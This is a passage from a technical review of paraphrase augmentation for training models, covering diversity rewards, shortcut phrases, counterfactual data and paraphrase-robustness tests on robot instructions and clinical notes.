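Counting openers is a rule applied after the model has written its candidates. In *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained the generator itself to produce varied text, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own outputs. Their rewriter changes the worked answers in the training data but not the questions, mainly to stop a model from losing general abilities when it is fine-tuned on maths. The same reward for variety would also work for rewriting questions.

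For each problem, the rewriter produces ten solutions. A solution scores zero unless its final answer is correct and another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, accepts the reasoning. Solutions that pass get one point, plus bonuses for variety and for wording that the original model would be likely to produce.

The variety bonus starts from the distance between two solutions i and j with embeddings eᵢ and eⱼ:

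d(eᵢ, eⱼ) = (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)) / 2

This is 0 for embeddings that point the same way and 1 for opposite ones. The variety D of a group is the average distance over all pairs in it. The bonus for solution k, before weighting, is the amount by which it raises this average:

bonus = max(0, D(whole group) − D(group without k))

Suppose three solutions pass the check. A and B are nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.9 and so a distance of 0.05. C has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each of them, which gives a distance of 0.25. The average distance over the three pairs is 0.18. Removing C lowers the average to 0.05, so C receives a bonus of 0.13. Removing either A or B raises it to 0.25, so neither receives a bonus. Only solutions that passed the check are compared, so the rewriter cannot gain the bonus by writing something different but wrong.

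The rewriter did best with both the bonus for likely wording and the bonus for variety, although the first favours familiar text and the second favours text unlike the rest of the group. Removing the variety bonus lowered the average maths score of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters from 21.1 to 20.2. Removing the bonus for likely wording lowered its average on general tests from 43.2 to 39.4. About 75% of the rewriter's solutions passed the check, compared with 66% for a method that used a fixed prompt. When a rewrite failed, the researchers kept the original solution.

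### How varied the rewrites should be

Variety is hard to measure. Counting distinct words is easy but can be misleading, because a misspelling counts as a new word. When Wang and colleagues compared DoAug with other methods, they scored vocabulary on a scale from 0 to 1. A method that imitates people's spelling mistakes scored 0.49, while one that bans words scored 0.35. Distances between embeddings are less sensitive to spelling, but they count a change of subject as variety.

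Cegin and colleagues used five generators, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, to test whether variety helps on six datasets of news, reviews and spoken commands. For each label, they took six original texts and collected paraphrases in two rounds, which produced training sets of about 200 to 700 examples. They then fine-tuned two classifiers, BERT-large and Mistral-7B, and repeated the whole process five times. The table compares each method with the plain instruction across the 30 combinations of generator and dataset. The last two columns count only statistically significant differences in accuracy.

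| Method | More distinct words | BERT better / worse | Mistral better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned words | 30 | 1 / 3 | 9 / 2 |
| Hints | 9 | 3 / 0 | 14 / 0 |
| Chaining | 10 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 0 |

Banning words produced the most varied paraphrases, but classifiers performed best when trained on paraphrases generated with hints. Compared with the plain instruction, hints raised average accuracy by 1% to 11% for Mistral and by 0.6% to 2.5% for BERT. Combining hints and banned words was worse than using one of them alone, possibly because the instructions became too complicated.

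The increase in variety was small, about 2–10%, and Cegin and colleagues report that it was not statistically significant. It is probably real, because variety rose in all 30 combinations, which would be very unlikely if banning words had no effect. But such a small difference is a weak test of whether variety matters. Cegin and colleagues also measured variety only in words and three-word sequences. Hints worked better with unusual paraphrases as examples than with random ones, in 29 of 30 combinations for BERT and 27 for Mistral, so the unusual examples may have added variety that counting words does not detect.

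The DoAug study reaches a more favourable conclusion about variety. Its method scores how informative each example is, discards the lowest third and keeps the middle third unchanged. For each example in the top third, it keeps the original and adds whichever of five paraphrases is farthest from it. The study applied this method to 12 datasets, each cut to 1,200 examples, and trained BERT-base on the results. Accuracy rose by an average of 10.5% relative to the original data, compared with 6.8% for the next best method.

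Much of this gain came from selecting examples and adding paraphrases, rather than from making the paraphrases more varied. Averaged over the study's 12 datasets, accuracy was 67.6% with the original data and 70.2% with the selected examples alone. Adding paraphrases from the model before its preference training, without choosing the farthest, raised it to 72.9%. The two steps that increase variety added only 0.6 points, bringing it to 73.6%, although the full method scored higher on every dataset. When the researchers chose the examples at random but used the varied paraphrases, the average fell to 70.4%.

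Inserting punctuation marks at random, one of the rival methods, adds no new words, yet it improved accuracy by 6.75%, more than plain prompting (5.6%) and about as much as banned words (6.76%). Some of the benefit of augmentation in these small datasets may simply come from having more examples to train on, or from noise that makes the originals harder to memorise.

*Adam's Law* appears to recommend against varied wording. Lu and colleagues argue that when several wordings have the same meaning, developers should prefer the most common one, because a language model has probably seen more text like it. They estimate how common a sentence is by taking the geometric mean of its words' frequencies in a large body of text. Two words with frequencies of 100 and 1 per million would give 10 per million. The estimate ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish a stock phrase from the same words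 in another order.

Their evidence is strongest for prompts. On the 738 maths problems that passed the annotators' check, DeepSeek-V3 solved 63.6% with the rare wording and 71.5% with the common wording. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B also improved by about eight percentage points.

The results for training are less clear. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to translate English into four languages, using English sentences in rare wording, common wording or an even mix of both. The table gives chrF scores, which measure the overlap in short character sequences between a translation and a reference translation.

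| English wording in training | Kabuverdianu | Kikuyu | Pangasinan | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 39.4 | 26.2 | 34.0 | 33.6 |
| Common | 40.7 | 26.5 | 33.5 | 35.1 |
| Half of each | 40.8 | 26.8 | 35.3 | 34.2 |

The mixture did best for three of the four languages. On BLEU, a measure based on whole words, it did best for two and common wording did best for the other two. The highest scores overall came from common wording with the rarest sentences placed first. That result is at least as much evidence for the ordering as for the choice of words. All the translations were poor, with BLEU scores below 6 out of 100.

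These findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Cegin and colleagues found that adding a few more distinct words did not reliably help, while the DoAug results suggest that greater variety helps slightly. Lu and colleagues mainly compared training on one wording of each sentence with training on another. They accept that training on all the paraphrases may be best if the budget allows, and offer their rule for limited budgets. They also use "common" to mean common in general English, so a common wording can still be missing from the shop's messages. But applying the rule to every message would probably turn most of the delivery questions into "Where is my parcel?" and so create a new frequent phrase in the shop's data.

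None of the three studies measured whether a classifier had stopped relying on a particular phrase. Cegin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used ordinary test sets, on which a classifier that relies on a shortcut can still score well. Their results therefore reflect general accuracy, and varied paraphrases could matter more for accuracy on reworded text than these averages suggest.

The kind of variety may matter more than the amount. Chen and colleagues found that direct rewrites of a request had little effect on GPT-5.6 Terra's scores, which changed by −2.6 to +0.3 points on three benchmarks. Indirect requests lowered its scores on all three, by 3.2 points on questions about emails, 10.7 on workplace tasks and 22.4 on conversations that required tools. A shop could collect thousands of direct questions about parcels, with a large vocabulary and no repeated openers, and still have no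 indirect message such as "I was hoping to wear the boots this weekend".

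## What paraphrasing does to the correlation, and what it leaves in place

The argument for training on paraphrases has five steps:

1. A phrase predicts the label in the training data.
2. The model relies on the phrase.
3. Rewriting removes the phrase from many examples.
4. The model must then rely on what the rewrites have in common.
5. What they have in common is the meaning.

A developer can check the first three with counts and simple tests. Most objections to paraphrase augmentation concern the last two.

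### Checking that there is a shortcut to remove

Many phrases in real datasets are as skewed as in the shop example. In SNLI, "is outside" occurs 4,652 times, 79% of them in examples labelled entailment, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025).

A phrase's skew towards one label does not prove that the model relies on the phrase. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) describes a way to check this with ordinary test data. Among the test examples that contain a suspect word, it compares the model's accuracy on those with the word's usual label and those with an unusual one. In the shop's test set, a model that follows the phrase rule correctly labels the 80 delivery messages that contain the phrase and mislabels the 20 refund messages that contain it. If the 20 errors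 had fallen at random among these 100 messages, the chance of their landing on exactly those 20 refund messages would be about 1 in 5 × 10²⁰.

That test needs a list of candidate patterns. *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model read batches of unlabelled training texts and propose surface patterns, each with short code that returns true or false for any text. Another model later writes counterfactual edits, which are used to check whether the classifier depends on a pattern.

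### How far four rewrites dilute the phrase

Suppose the shop keeps its 800 messages and adds four rewrites of each, for a total of 4,000. Of the rewrites of messages that contain "could you please check", 10% keep the phrase, and the generator never adds it to rewrites of other messages. The 320 delivery messages with the phrase yield 1,280 rewrites, of which 128 keep it, so 448 delivery messages now contain it. The 80 refund messages with the phrase yield 320 rewrites, of which 32 keep it, so 112 refund messages now contain it. The phrase now appears in 560 of the 4,000 messages, or 14%, down from half.

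The phrase rule is right about the 448 delivery messages that have the phrase and the 1,888 refund messages that lack it. That is 58.4% of the total, down from 80%. With r rewrites per message, of which a share k keep the phrase, the rule's accuracy is

0.5 + 0.3 × (1 + rk) / (1 + r)

Ten rewrites per message would lower the rule's accuracy only a little further, to 55.5%, and no number of rewrites would bring it below 53%. The share of rewrites that keep the phrase matters more. If half of them kept it, the rule would still be 68% accurate with four rewrites per message.

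In the two-feature model described earlier, paraphrasing lowers the phrase's weight after the first training step from 0.30 to 0.084, below the meaning feature's 0.15. The phrase still moves the score more, by 0.084 against 0.045, because the meaning feature is small. But meaning overtakes it at step 7 instead of step 42. Much of this gain comes from the larger dataset, since each step now processes five times as many messages. The model processes 28,000 messages before it gets everything right, compared with 33,600 without the rewrites.

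Rewriting does not change what the phrase indicates when it appears. Of the 560 messages that contain it, 448 are about deliveries, which is still 80%. The z-score rises from about 12 to about 14 because the phrase occurs more often in total, although rewrites of the same message are not independent evidence. But among messages without the phrase, the share about refunds falls from 80% to 55%.

The two-feature model makes the remedy look better than it is because it forces the presence and absence of the phrase to have equal and opposite effects. Most classifiers also add a constant to the score, which lets the two effects differ. After long training, such a classifier would give "Could you please check order 4471?" a two-thirds probability of being about a delivery, whether or not the shop had added the rewrites. Rewriting therefore makes the shortcut less useful to learn but doesn't reverse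 it, because the new data contain no more counterexamples than the old data did.

### Balancing the labels

To remove the correlation, the shop needs more refund messages with the phrase and more delivery messages without it. Collecting 240 of each would give each of the four combinations of phrase and topic 320 messages.

| Training data | Messages | Phrase in delivery messages | Phrase in refund messages | Phrase rule correct | Phrase weight after one step |
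|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 800 | 320 | 80 | 80% | 0.30 |
| With four rewrites each | 4,000 | 448 | 112 | 58.4% | 0.084 |
| Balanced | 1,280 | 320 | 320 | 50% | 0 |
| With one counterfactual each | 1,600 | 400 | 400 | 50% | 0 |

The 480 new messages weaken this phrase's correlation with the label more than 3,200 rewrites do, but only if the shop knows which phrase to balance. If it does, it can also balance the phrase with paraphrases. "Could you please check where my refund is?" is a faithful rewording of "Where is my refund?", so the shop could ask the generator to add the phrase to 336 of the refund rewrites that lack it. The phrase would then appear 448 times under each label.

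The Tülu 3 experiment with the stock ending "I hope it is correct" is closer to balancing than to dilution. The two-part maths question is the cue and the ending is the learned response, so the solutions that Murray and colleagues added without the ending kept the cue and changed the response. The correctly answered questions about real inventors did the same. A rewrite that drops the cue, as most of the shop's rewrites do, is not a counterexample to the correlation.

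### Counterfactual examples

Counterfactual examples, in the last row of the table, do not require anyone to identify the phrase. If an editor changes "Could you please check where my parcel is?" to "Could you please check where my refund is?", the phrase occurs once under each label. So does every other feature the editor leaves in place, including ones nobody has noticed.

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to write such examples for film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs. One worker turned a complaint about a scene in a sports film into praise by changing "worst" to "wildest" and raising the rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers trained several classifiers, including BERT and a support vector machine (SVM), a simple model that here used only word frequencies. The table gives their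 accuracy in per cent on original and edited test reviews.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 1,700 originals and 1,700 edited | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

The second and last rows are the fair comparison because they use equal numbers of reviews. With edited reviews in the training data, each model scored about one or two points lower on original reviews, but the SVM scored 33 points higher on edited ones. Even training on 19,000 originals helped the SVM far less. The models trained only on originals treated "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. Workers had no reason to change either word, so each appeared equally often under both labels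 in the combined data and stopped predicting the verdict.

The edited test reviews came from the same workers as the edited training reviews, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with their style. Yelp reviews, which cover other subjects, are a better test. On these, training on the combined data instead of the same number of originals raised the SVM's accuracy from 81.8% to 87.6% and BERT's from 85.3% to 89.4%. These gains still do not prove that the models stopped using shortcuts. *Think Twice* (2023) found that question-answering models trained directly on a new dataset still relied on biased features more than people do, so a model can score well on new data by learning that data's shortcuts.

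In *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) analyse a linear model with two features, one that causes the label and one that is only correlated with it. If the causal feature is measured perfectly, the model gives it all the weight. If it is measured imprecisely, some of the weight moves to the other feature, and adding random noise to that other feature moves weight back. This theory also bears on paraphrasing, which acts somewhat like such noise because it varies incidental wording.

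The researchers tested the theory by replacing words in film reviews with random ones. When they replaced the words that people had marked as reasons for the verdict, an SVM's accuracy on Yelp reviews fell by about 29 points. When they replaced other words, it rose by 1.5 points, although accuracy on film reviews fell by about 10. On sentence pairs, noise in the unmarked words lowered BERT's accuracy on new data by 2 to 6 points, compared with 21 to 32 for noise in the marked words. Replacing unmarked words is therefore much less harmful than replacing marked ones, but these results only weakly support the idea that it improves generalisation. A good paraphrase should do better than random words because it remains readable.

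### Why the variety of edits matters

Counterfactual examples can teach a model to attend only to what the editors changed. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the example of two children eating a pizza. If an editor always makes a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking", the verb alone predicts the label in the training data. The model may then miss a contradiction that comes from changing "two" to "three". They also prove that, for a linear model, editing only some of the relevant features can give worse results than no augmentation if the edited features carry too little of the signal.

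They sorted the edits to SNLI pairs by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, using 1,400 examples each time. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three types of edit.

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited SNLI pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Pairs with replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Pairs with inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |

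Training on one kind of edit helped on tests of the same kind but did worse than training on ordinary data on the others. Mixing more types of edit without adding examples raised accuracy on MNLI. Even with the full range of edits, the data helped only in training sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples. The workers' habits also strengthened an old shortcut by tying negation words even more closely to contradictions, and accuracy on pairs where negation was misleading fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

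There are at least two ways to make the edits more varied. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model make larger, freer changes, which in some settings worked better than people's minimal edits. *CoBA* (2025) aims to counter several biases at once by breaking a text into short statements of fact before changing it. It also reports that data generated to correct one model may not work for another.

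Joshi and He point out that paraphrases make a model less sensitive to irrelevant changes, while counterfactual examples make it more sensitive to changes that matter. A shop that used only paraphrases would have no examples of the small changes that turn a delivery message into a refund request.

### Models that drop the cue and learn nothing better

Weakening a shortcut does not guarantee that the model learns the task. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, tested this with sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of a 2, and the true rule was one of four patterns, such as two equal numbers side by side. Each of the 200,000 initial examples contained both the 2 and the pattern, or neither. The researchers then added examples with only one of them.

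Examples with the cue but not the pattern correspond to refund messages that contain the shop's phrase. They taught a small network not to rely on the cue, but did not significantly improve how well it recognised the pattern when the cue was missing. For the hardest pattern, the network could stop using the cue and still make little use of the pattern, even when the cue appeared without the pattern as often as with it.

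Paraphrases mostly supply the opposite kind of example, the pattern without the cue. In the shop, rewriting raises the number of delivery messages without the phrase from 80 to 1,552. Jha and colleagues found that such examples improved recognition of the pattern. An increase of one standard deviation in their number (on a logarithmic scale) was associated with a rise of 0.46 standard deviations in accuracy on sequences with only the pattern, and a fall of 0.14 on sequences with only the cue. By analogy, the shop's rewrites should help with a delivery question that lacks the phrase, but may not help with a refund request that contains it.

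When these examples made up less than about 1% of the training data, the network mostly switched from treating a missing cue as a sign of the negative label to treating it as a sign of the positive one. This raised some scores and lowered others, even though the network wasn't using the pattern. Anyone who checked only the scores that rose would have wrongly concluded that the network had learned it.

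The best reply to this objection is that the network had no pretraining. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that large pretrained models may behave differently. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) argues that pretraining a model to fill in missing words protects it against simple cues. In its toy example, a network without that advantage stays for many steps at exactly the accuracy the cue alone gives, much as the shop's model stays at 80%. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports that pretraining also gives language models strong preferences about which task a set of ambiguous examples represents. If those preferences favour meaning, diluting the phrase may be enough.

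Pretraining does not always have this effect. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, planted two cues in the training data for BERT, then used standard methods to correct for one (the known cue) but not the other (the hidden cue). They measured how often the model's answers matched each cue, where 0.5 means the cue had no influence. In a task about comparing sums, giving less weight to examples that fitted the known cue lowered that cue's score from 0.98 to 0.50 but raised the hidden cue's from 0.61 to 0.90. The hidden cue's score also rose to 0.90 in a task about "and" and "or", even though the model had learned the task well enough to get 99.7% of the examples without cues right.

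These methods correct for a cue the developer has already identified. Paraphrasing changes much of the wording at once, so it should also dilute cues nobody has found, as long as they are in the wording. The experiment did not include paraphrases, so it did not test this advantage.

### When balancing words skews word pairs

Serrano and colleagues tried to correct thousands of correlations at once by weighting the training examples so that every common word would be about equally associated with each label. For SNLI, this reduced the average imbalance of 3,866 words from 0.057 to 0.040, where 0 is perfect balance. But in a sample of 200 word pairs, the average imbalance rose from 0.059 to 0.122. Pairs also became more skewed in the two other datasets where the method had balanced single words.

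The same effect can occur in the shop's data. Suppose 20 delivery messages and 20 refund messages end with "kind regards", and all 40 contain "could you please check". To balance the phrase by weighting, the shop counts each of the 80 refund messages that contain it four times. The sign-off then has a weight of 80 under refunds and 20 under deliveries, so an ending that was evenly split is now as skewed as the original phrase was.

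RoBERTa-large models trained on the reweighted SNLI data still did significantly better when words appeared with their usual labels, although the evidence was weaker than before. The same was true for a set of paired questions, but not for a third dataset, where the bias was already slight. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the models may also have seen too little variety, because reweighting makes unusual examples count for more but doesn't add new ones. They conclude that changing the training data may not be enough to remove such biases.

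Their result is stronger evidence against reweighting than against paraphrasing. They added no text, to avoid introducing a language model's habits. Four rewrites of every message add text but leave the relative weight of the original messages unchanged, so the sign-off would stay balanced. The new sentences could still contain skewed word pairs of their own, which the shop would have to count.

### What the rewrites have in common besides meaning

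A faithful paraphrase keeps the subject of a message as well as the request. Suppose "shoes" were as skewed as the shop's phrase, but towards refunds, because shoes often don't fit. Every rewrite of a message about shoes would still mention them or use a word like "trainers". In the formula above, k would be 1, and a rule based on shoes would stay at 80% however many rewrites the shop added.

Models do learn such links. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which most training reviews that mention food are positive. A model then misreads a complaint about a "Thai steak", although those words never appeared in training. The researchers measured this kind of bias by comparing accuracy on reviews with and without a topic, separately for positive and negative reviews. A bias towards "positive" raises accuracy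 on positive reviews that mention the topic and lowers it on negative ones. For a small version of BERT, the difference between these two changes was 12 points for music in film reviews and about 1 point for colour in shoe reviews. The colour difference rose to 15 points when the researchers removed the colour reviews with the less common verdict.

Counterfactual examples can correct a topic's skew towards one label. Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT write such examples to balance the labels, which reduced the bias without loss of accuracy and worked better than deleting words. Looser rewriting can also help. If the label depends only on what the customer wants, the generator can replace the shoes with a kettle, and the result still counts as a paraphrase for this task even though it describes a different purchase. The generator can usually change actors' names in film reviews for the same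 reason.

Rewrites may also fail to preserve the meaning. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that language models often changed what writers meant when helping with essays. Extensive use led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question. Rewrites that removed the writer's opinion would be useless for training a model to recognise opinions. A generator has less opportunity to change the meaning when it rewords a single sentence. In the shop's example, if a tenth of the rewrites lost all sign of their topic, the meaning feature's first-step weight would fall from 0.15 to 0.138, still above the phrase's 0.084.

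The rewrites also share the generator's habits. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, and about 50% of the time when it saw only the first word or word fragment. Accuracy stayed above 90% after another model rephrased the texts. Changing the randomness of the output had little effect on a model's style. A shop that wants more variety would therefore do better to have a second generator rewrite the customers' messages than the first generator's rewrites.

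Rewriting both topics with the same generator and counting openers by topic should keep the generator's stock phrases balanced between them. But even balanced phrases can reveal that a message is a rewrite. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton worried that their models might learn to treat original and edited reviews differently, and BERT could tell the two apart 77.3% of the time. In the shop, the phrase rule still works for about 80% of the original messages, so a flexible model could rely on the phrase when a message looks like a customer's and on meaning when it looks like a generator's. It would pass a test of more rewrites from the same generator but fail when a customer used new words. To detect this, the shop would need test messages that people had reworded.

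## Tests of paraphrase augmentation on instructions and labelled tasks

A model's score can rise after training on paraphrases for reasons unrelated to them, such as the extra training itself. Suppose the shop's model gets 60% of reworded messages right, and 85% after the shop retrains it with paraphrases. If a second model gets 80% right after the same amount of extra training on the original messages, the paraphrases account for only 5 of the 25 points gained. Researchers call the second model a matched control.

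The test also needs phrasings that the developers kept out of training. Some of these should come from a second generator or, better, from people. The tester must also check that the model still uses the text at all.

### Ten robot instructions in 210 wordings

Li and colleagues ran a test with all of these features except the second generator. They used OpenVLA, the robot-control model whose success rate fell from 85.6% to 47.6% when they reworded its ten training instructions, a paraphrase cost of −38.0 points. Each instruction tells the robot to put a black bowl on a plate and specifies which of two bowls to take, such as the one next to the ramekin or the one on the stove.

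They retrained OpenVLA on its own training demonstrations, keeping the recorded movements but replacing each instruction with a random paraphrase from a pool of 21 per task (210 in all). The retraining took 2,000 steps and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The control had the same demonstrations, settings and number of steps, but kept the original instructions. The held-out phrasings were more conversational than the training ones, with polite openings and filler words. Each model made 250 attempts with each kind of wording, from the same starting positions. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

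| Model | Original wording | Paraphrases from the training pool | Held-out phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 85.6 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| Control | 82.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 |
| Retrained on paraphrases | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |

After the model was retrained on paraphrases, paraphrasing the wording changed its score by +2.0 points. This is effectively zero, since two runs of the same unmodified model also differed by 2.0 points. The control's score still changed by −32.0, so extra practice explains little of the improvement. When the researchers repeated the training with a different random seed, the changes were −2.0 for the model trained on paraphrases and −36.8 for the control.

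The held-out phrasings are the better evidence, because the model cannot have memorised them. They were slightly easier than the other paraphrases, since OpenVLA had done better on them even before retraining. But the control was tested on the same phrasings, and the model trained on paraphrases scored 27 points higher.

Retraining lowered success with the original wording by 4.0 points, and by 2.8 points in the control. Neither drop is clearly distinguishable from chance, and their similar size suggests that any real loss came from retraining itself. A longer run with a higher learning rate (larger adjustments at each step) reduced that success rate to about 76% in both models.

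Some kinds of rewording did much more damage than others.

| Type of rewording | Cost before retraining | Cost after training on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms in the same sentence structure | −14.8 | +0.8 |
| New sentence structure | −48.0 | −2.4 |
| Typing errors and odd capitals | −28.8 | −6.8 |
| Conversational phrasing (held out) | −28.0 | +2.0 |

New sentence structures reduced OpenVLA's performance three times as much as new words did, so the model depended even more on the pattern of its instructions than on their vocabulary. Augmenting the data only with synonyms would have left out the rewordings that mattered most. Retraining on other kinds of paraphrase also removed most of the loss from typing errors, even though the retraining data contained none. The remaining loss of 6.8 points could be due to chance, allowing for the number of comparisons.

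The same method worked on a second set of tasks, LIBERO-Goal, in which the robot faces one scene and only the instruction determines whether it should, say, open a drawer or turn on the stove. Before retraining, paraphrasing the instructions lowered the success rate by 36.8 percentage points. After retraining, the drop was 4.0 points, compared with 43.6 for the control. For OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger version of the model with an extra camera on the robot's wrist, the drop shrank from 10.4 points to zero, compared with 10.0 for the control. Retraining also lowered this model's success with the original wording from 100% to 96.8%, and the control showed a similar decline, so a developer whose users would always give the original instructions might reasonably choose not to retrain it.

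### Whether the robot still follows its instructions

To check that the retrained model still used its instructions, Li and colleagues gave it the instruction for one task in the scene of another. They counted an attempt as a success if the robot completed the scene's usual task, which it should not do if it follows the words. A blank instruction would be a weaker check, because a model might fail simply through never having met an empty instruction. From the two success rates, they calculated the share of the model's success that depends on the instruction:

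language share = (success with the right instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the right instruction

For OpenVLA before retraining, this is (85.6 − 2.4) / 85.6, or 97%. After retraining it is (81.6 − 2.8) / 81.6, also 97%, so the model did not become robust by ignoring its instructions.

OpenVLA-OFT shows why the check is necessary. On a set of tasks where the robot fetches a named grocery item, it fetched the scene's usual item in 96% of attempts even when the instruction named a different one. Its language share there is 2%, so paraphrasing could hardly harm its performance, and the measured drop of 1.6 points is within the margin of error. That small drop alone could be mistaken for a good command of language. The model's low use of language partly explains its apparent robustness on most of the benchmark, but a model can also be robust while using the words. π0.5,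 a robot model of a different design, had a language share of 67% on the grocery tasks and showed no loss from paraphrasing.

The wrong-instruction check covers changes from one known task to another, but not smaller changes in what the user wants. The evidence on those smaller changes is less reassuring. As described earlier, one of the researchers judged that 78 of 240 paraphrases changed the task, even though a language model had approved them. Under the strict criterion used, a paraphrase passed only if a robot that did exactly what the original instruction said would also have done exactly what the paraphrase said. On the bowl tasks, 43% of the attempts with the standard mix of paraphrases used one that failed this test.

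The paraphrases judged to change the task were also in the training pool. If the researcher judged them correctly, the model was trained to make the original movements in response to different requests, and so to overlook differences. The results are compatible with this. On these paraphrases, the control's success was 40.2 points lower than with the original wording, compared with 25.9 points lower on the others. The model trained on paraphrases scored 1.9 points lower on the first group and 4.9 points higher on the second, about half the control's gap between the groups. Li and colleagues conclude that whether the model had become too insensitive cannot be settled by one person's labels. A better test would use counterfactual examples, with small edits that clearly require a different movement.

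### Combining answers instead of retraining

Li and colleagues tried to reduce a robot model's dependence on wording without retraining it. Their method resembles one used with language models, where developers often improve accuracy by sampling several answers to a question and taking the most common one. At every step, they gave OpenVLA the original instruction and three paraphrases, then executed whichever of the four proposed movements was closest to the other three. The table compares this with other ways of choosing a movement on the bowl tasks.

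| Movement executed | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Response to the original instruction | 85.6 |
| Response to one paraphrase | 47.6 |
| Most central of four: original and three paraphrases | 68.8 |
| Most central of three: paraphrases only | 53.2 |
| Response to the paraphrase with the highest model confidence | 57.6 |
| Most central of four random samples for one paraphrase | 58.0 |
| Most central of four random samples for the original | 86.4 |

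Users supply only their own wording, so only the rows without the original instruction are realistic. All of them score at least 27 points below the original instruction. Even when the original was one of the four instructions, combining the answers was worse than using the original alone.

A short calculation explains the failure. Let a* be the correct movement, and write the response to phrasing k as a* + bₖ + εₖ. The bias bₖ is the error that this phrasing causes every time, and εₖ is random error that averages zero. If the random errors are independent, the expected squared error of the mean of K responses is

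‖(1/K) Σ bₖ‖² + (1/K²) Σ E‖εₖ‖²

The first term is the square of the average bias, and the second is the remaining random error. Suppose the movement is a position along a line, measured in centimetres. The random error has a variance of 4, and four paraphrases have biases of 3, 4, 4 and 5. Using one of them at random gives an expected squared error of 16.5 + 4 = 20.5. Averaging all four gives 16 + 1 = 17. Averaging removes three-quarters of the random error but almost none of the bias, so the expected squared error is still much higher than that of the original instruction, which is 4 if its bias is zero.

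Averaging would work well if the biases cancelled. With biases of 4, −4, 4 and −4, the error would be only 1. The experiment suggests that OpenVLA's biases mostly did not cancel. The researchers executed the most central movement rather than the mean, but it comes from the same set of responses. Taking four samples for a single paraphrase raised success by 10 points, so it removed some random error but not the bias.

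Combining answers to several paraphrases suits language models better because they have trained on many phrasings, and several rewordings of a question may be about equally good. OpenVLA had trained on one phrasing per task, so every paraphrase was a worse prompt than the original. After the researchers retrained it on paraphrases, combining answers no longer did harm, but had no measurable benefit. Querying OpenVLA-OFT with four phrasings also took three times as long per decision as querying it with one, whereas the retraining took about an hour and only had to be done once.

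Another option is to replace the user's wording with the nearest training instruction. A simple comparison of letter sequences picked the right instruction for 95.5% of 1,398 paraphrases. For bowl instructions with a new sentence structure, it was right only 75.7% of the time, and each mistake would give the robot the wrong task. The method also requires a fixed list of possible requests.

### A second generator for clinical notes

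*RetiJev* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the benefit extends to wording from another generator, which the robot experiment did not test. It used small models that answer multiple-choice questions about eye disease. Some questions ask for a grade, such as the severity of retinal damage from diabetes, which published rules determine from the patient's findings.

This allowed an unusually strict check on the paraphrases. A program chose the findings and calculated the grade. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then wrote a clinical note that described the findings without giving the grade. In a separate call, the same model listed the findings in the note, and the program kept the note only if all the required values matched the originals. A paraphrase that changed 20 haemorrhages to 21 could make the label wrong, and asking only whether two notes mean the same might not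 reveal the error.

In a pilot study with three grading systems, the researchers trained one model with 0.8 billion parameters on standard notes and another on the same notes plus one paraphrase of each case. Neither model's training data included the test patients. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test notes | Trained on standard notes | Trained on standard notes and paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
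| Standard notes | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Paraphrases by the training generator | 83.0 | 99.5 |
| Paraphrases by another generator | 78.1 | 97.4 |

The two models perform almost equally on standard notes, so an ordinary test would not have shown that the second was better. Training on paraphrases removed nearly nine-tenths of the errors on notes by the other generator, Qwen3.8-Flash. The small remaining difference between the two generators' notes (99.5% and 97.4%) may mean that the model still depends somewhat on the training generator's style.

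The commercial model Jev 1.13, which had no special training on these rules, scored between 92% and 93% on all three kinds of note. The model trained only on standard notes scored higher than Jev on familiar wording but 14 points lower on unfamiliar wording.

The second model trained on an extra note for each case, so a fairer control would have trained on two standard notes per case. But the first model already applied the rules almost perfectly to standard notes, so a lack of practice with the rules is unlikely to explain the 19-point gap. The findings appear only in the note, so there is no need to check separately that the model reads its input.

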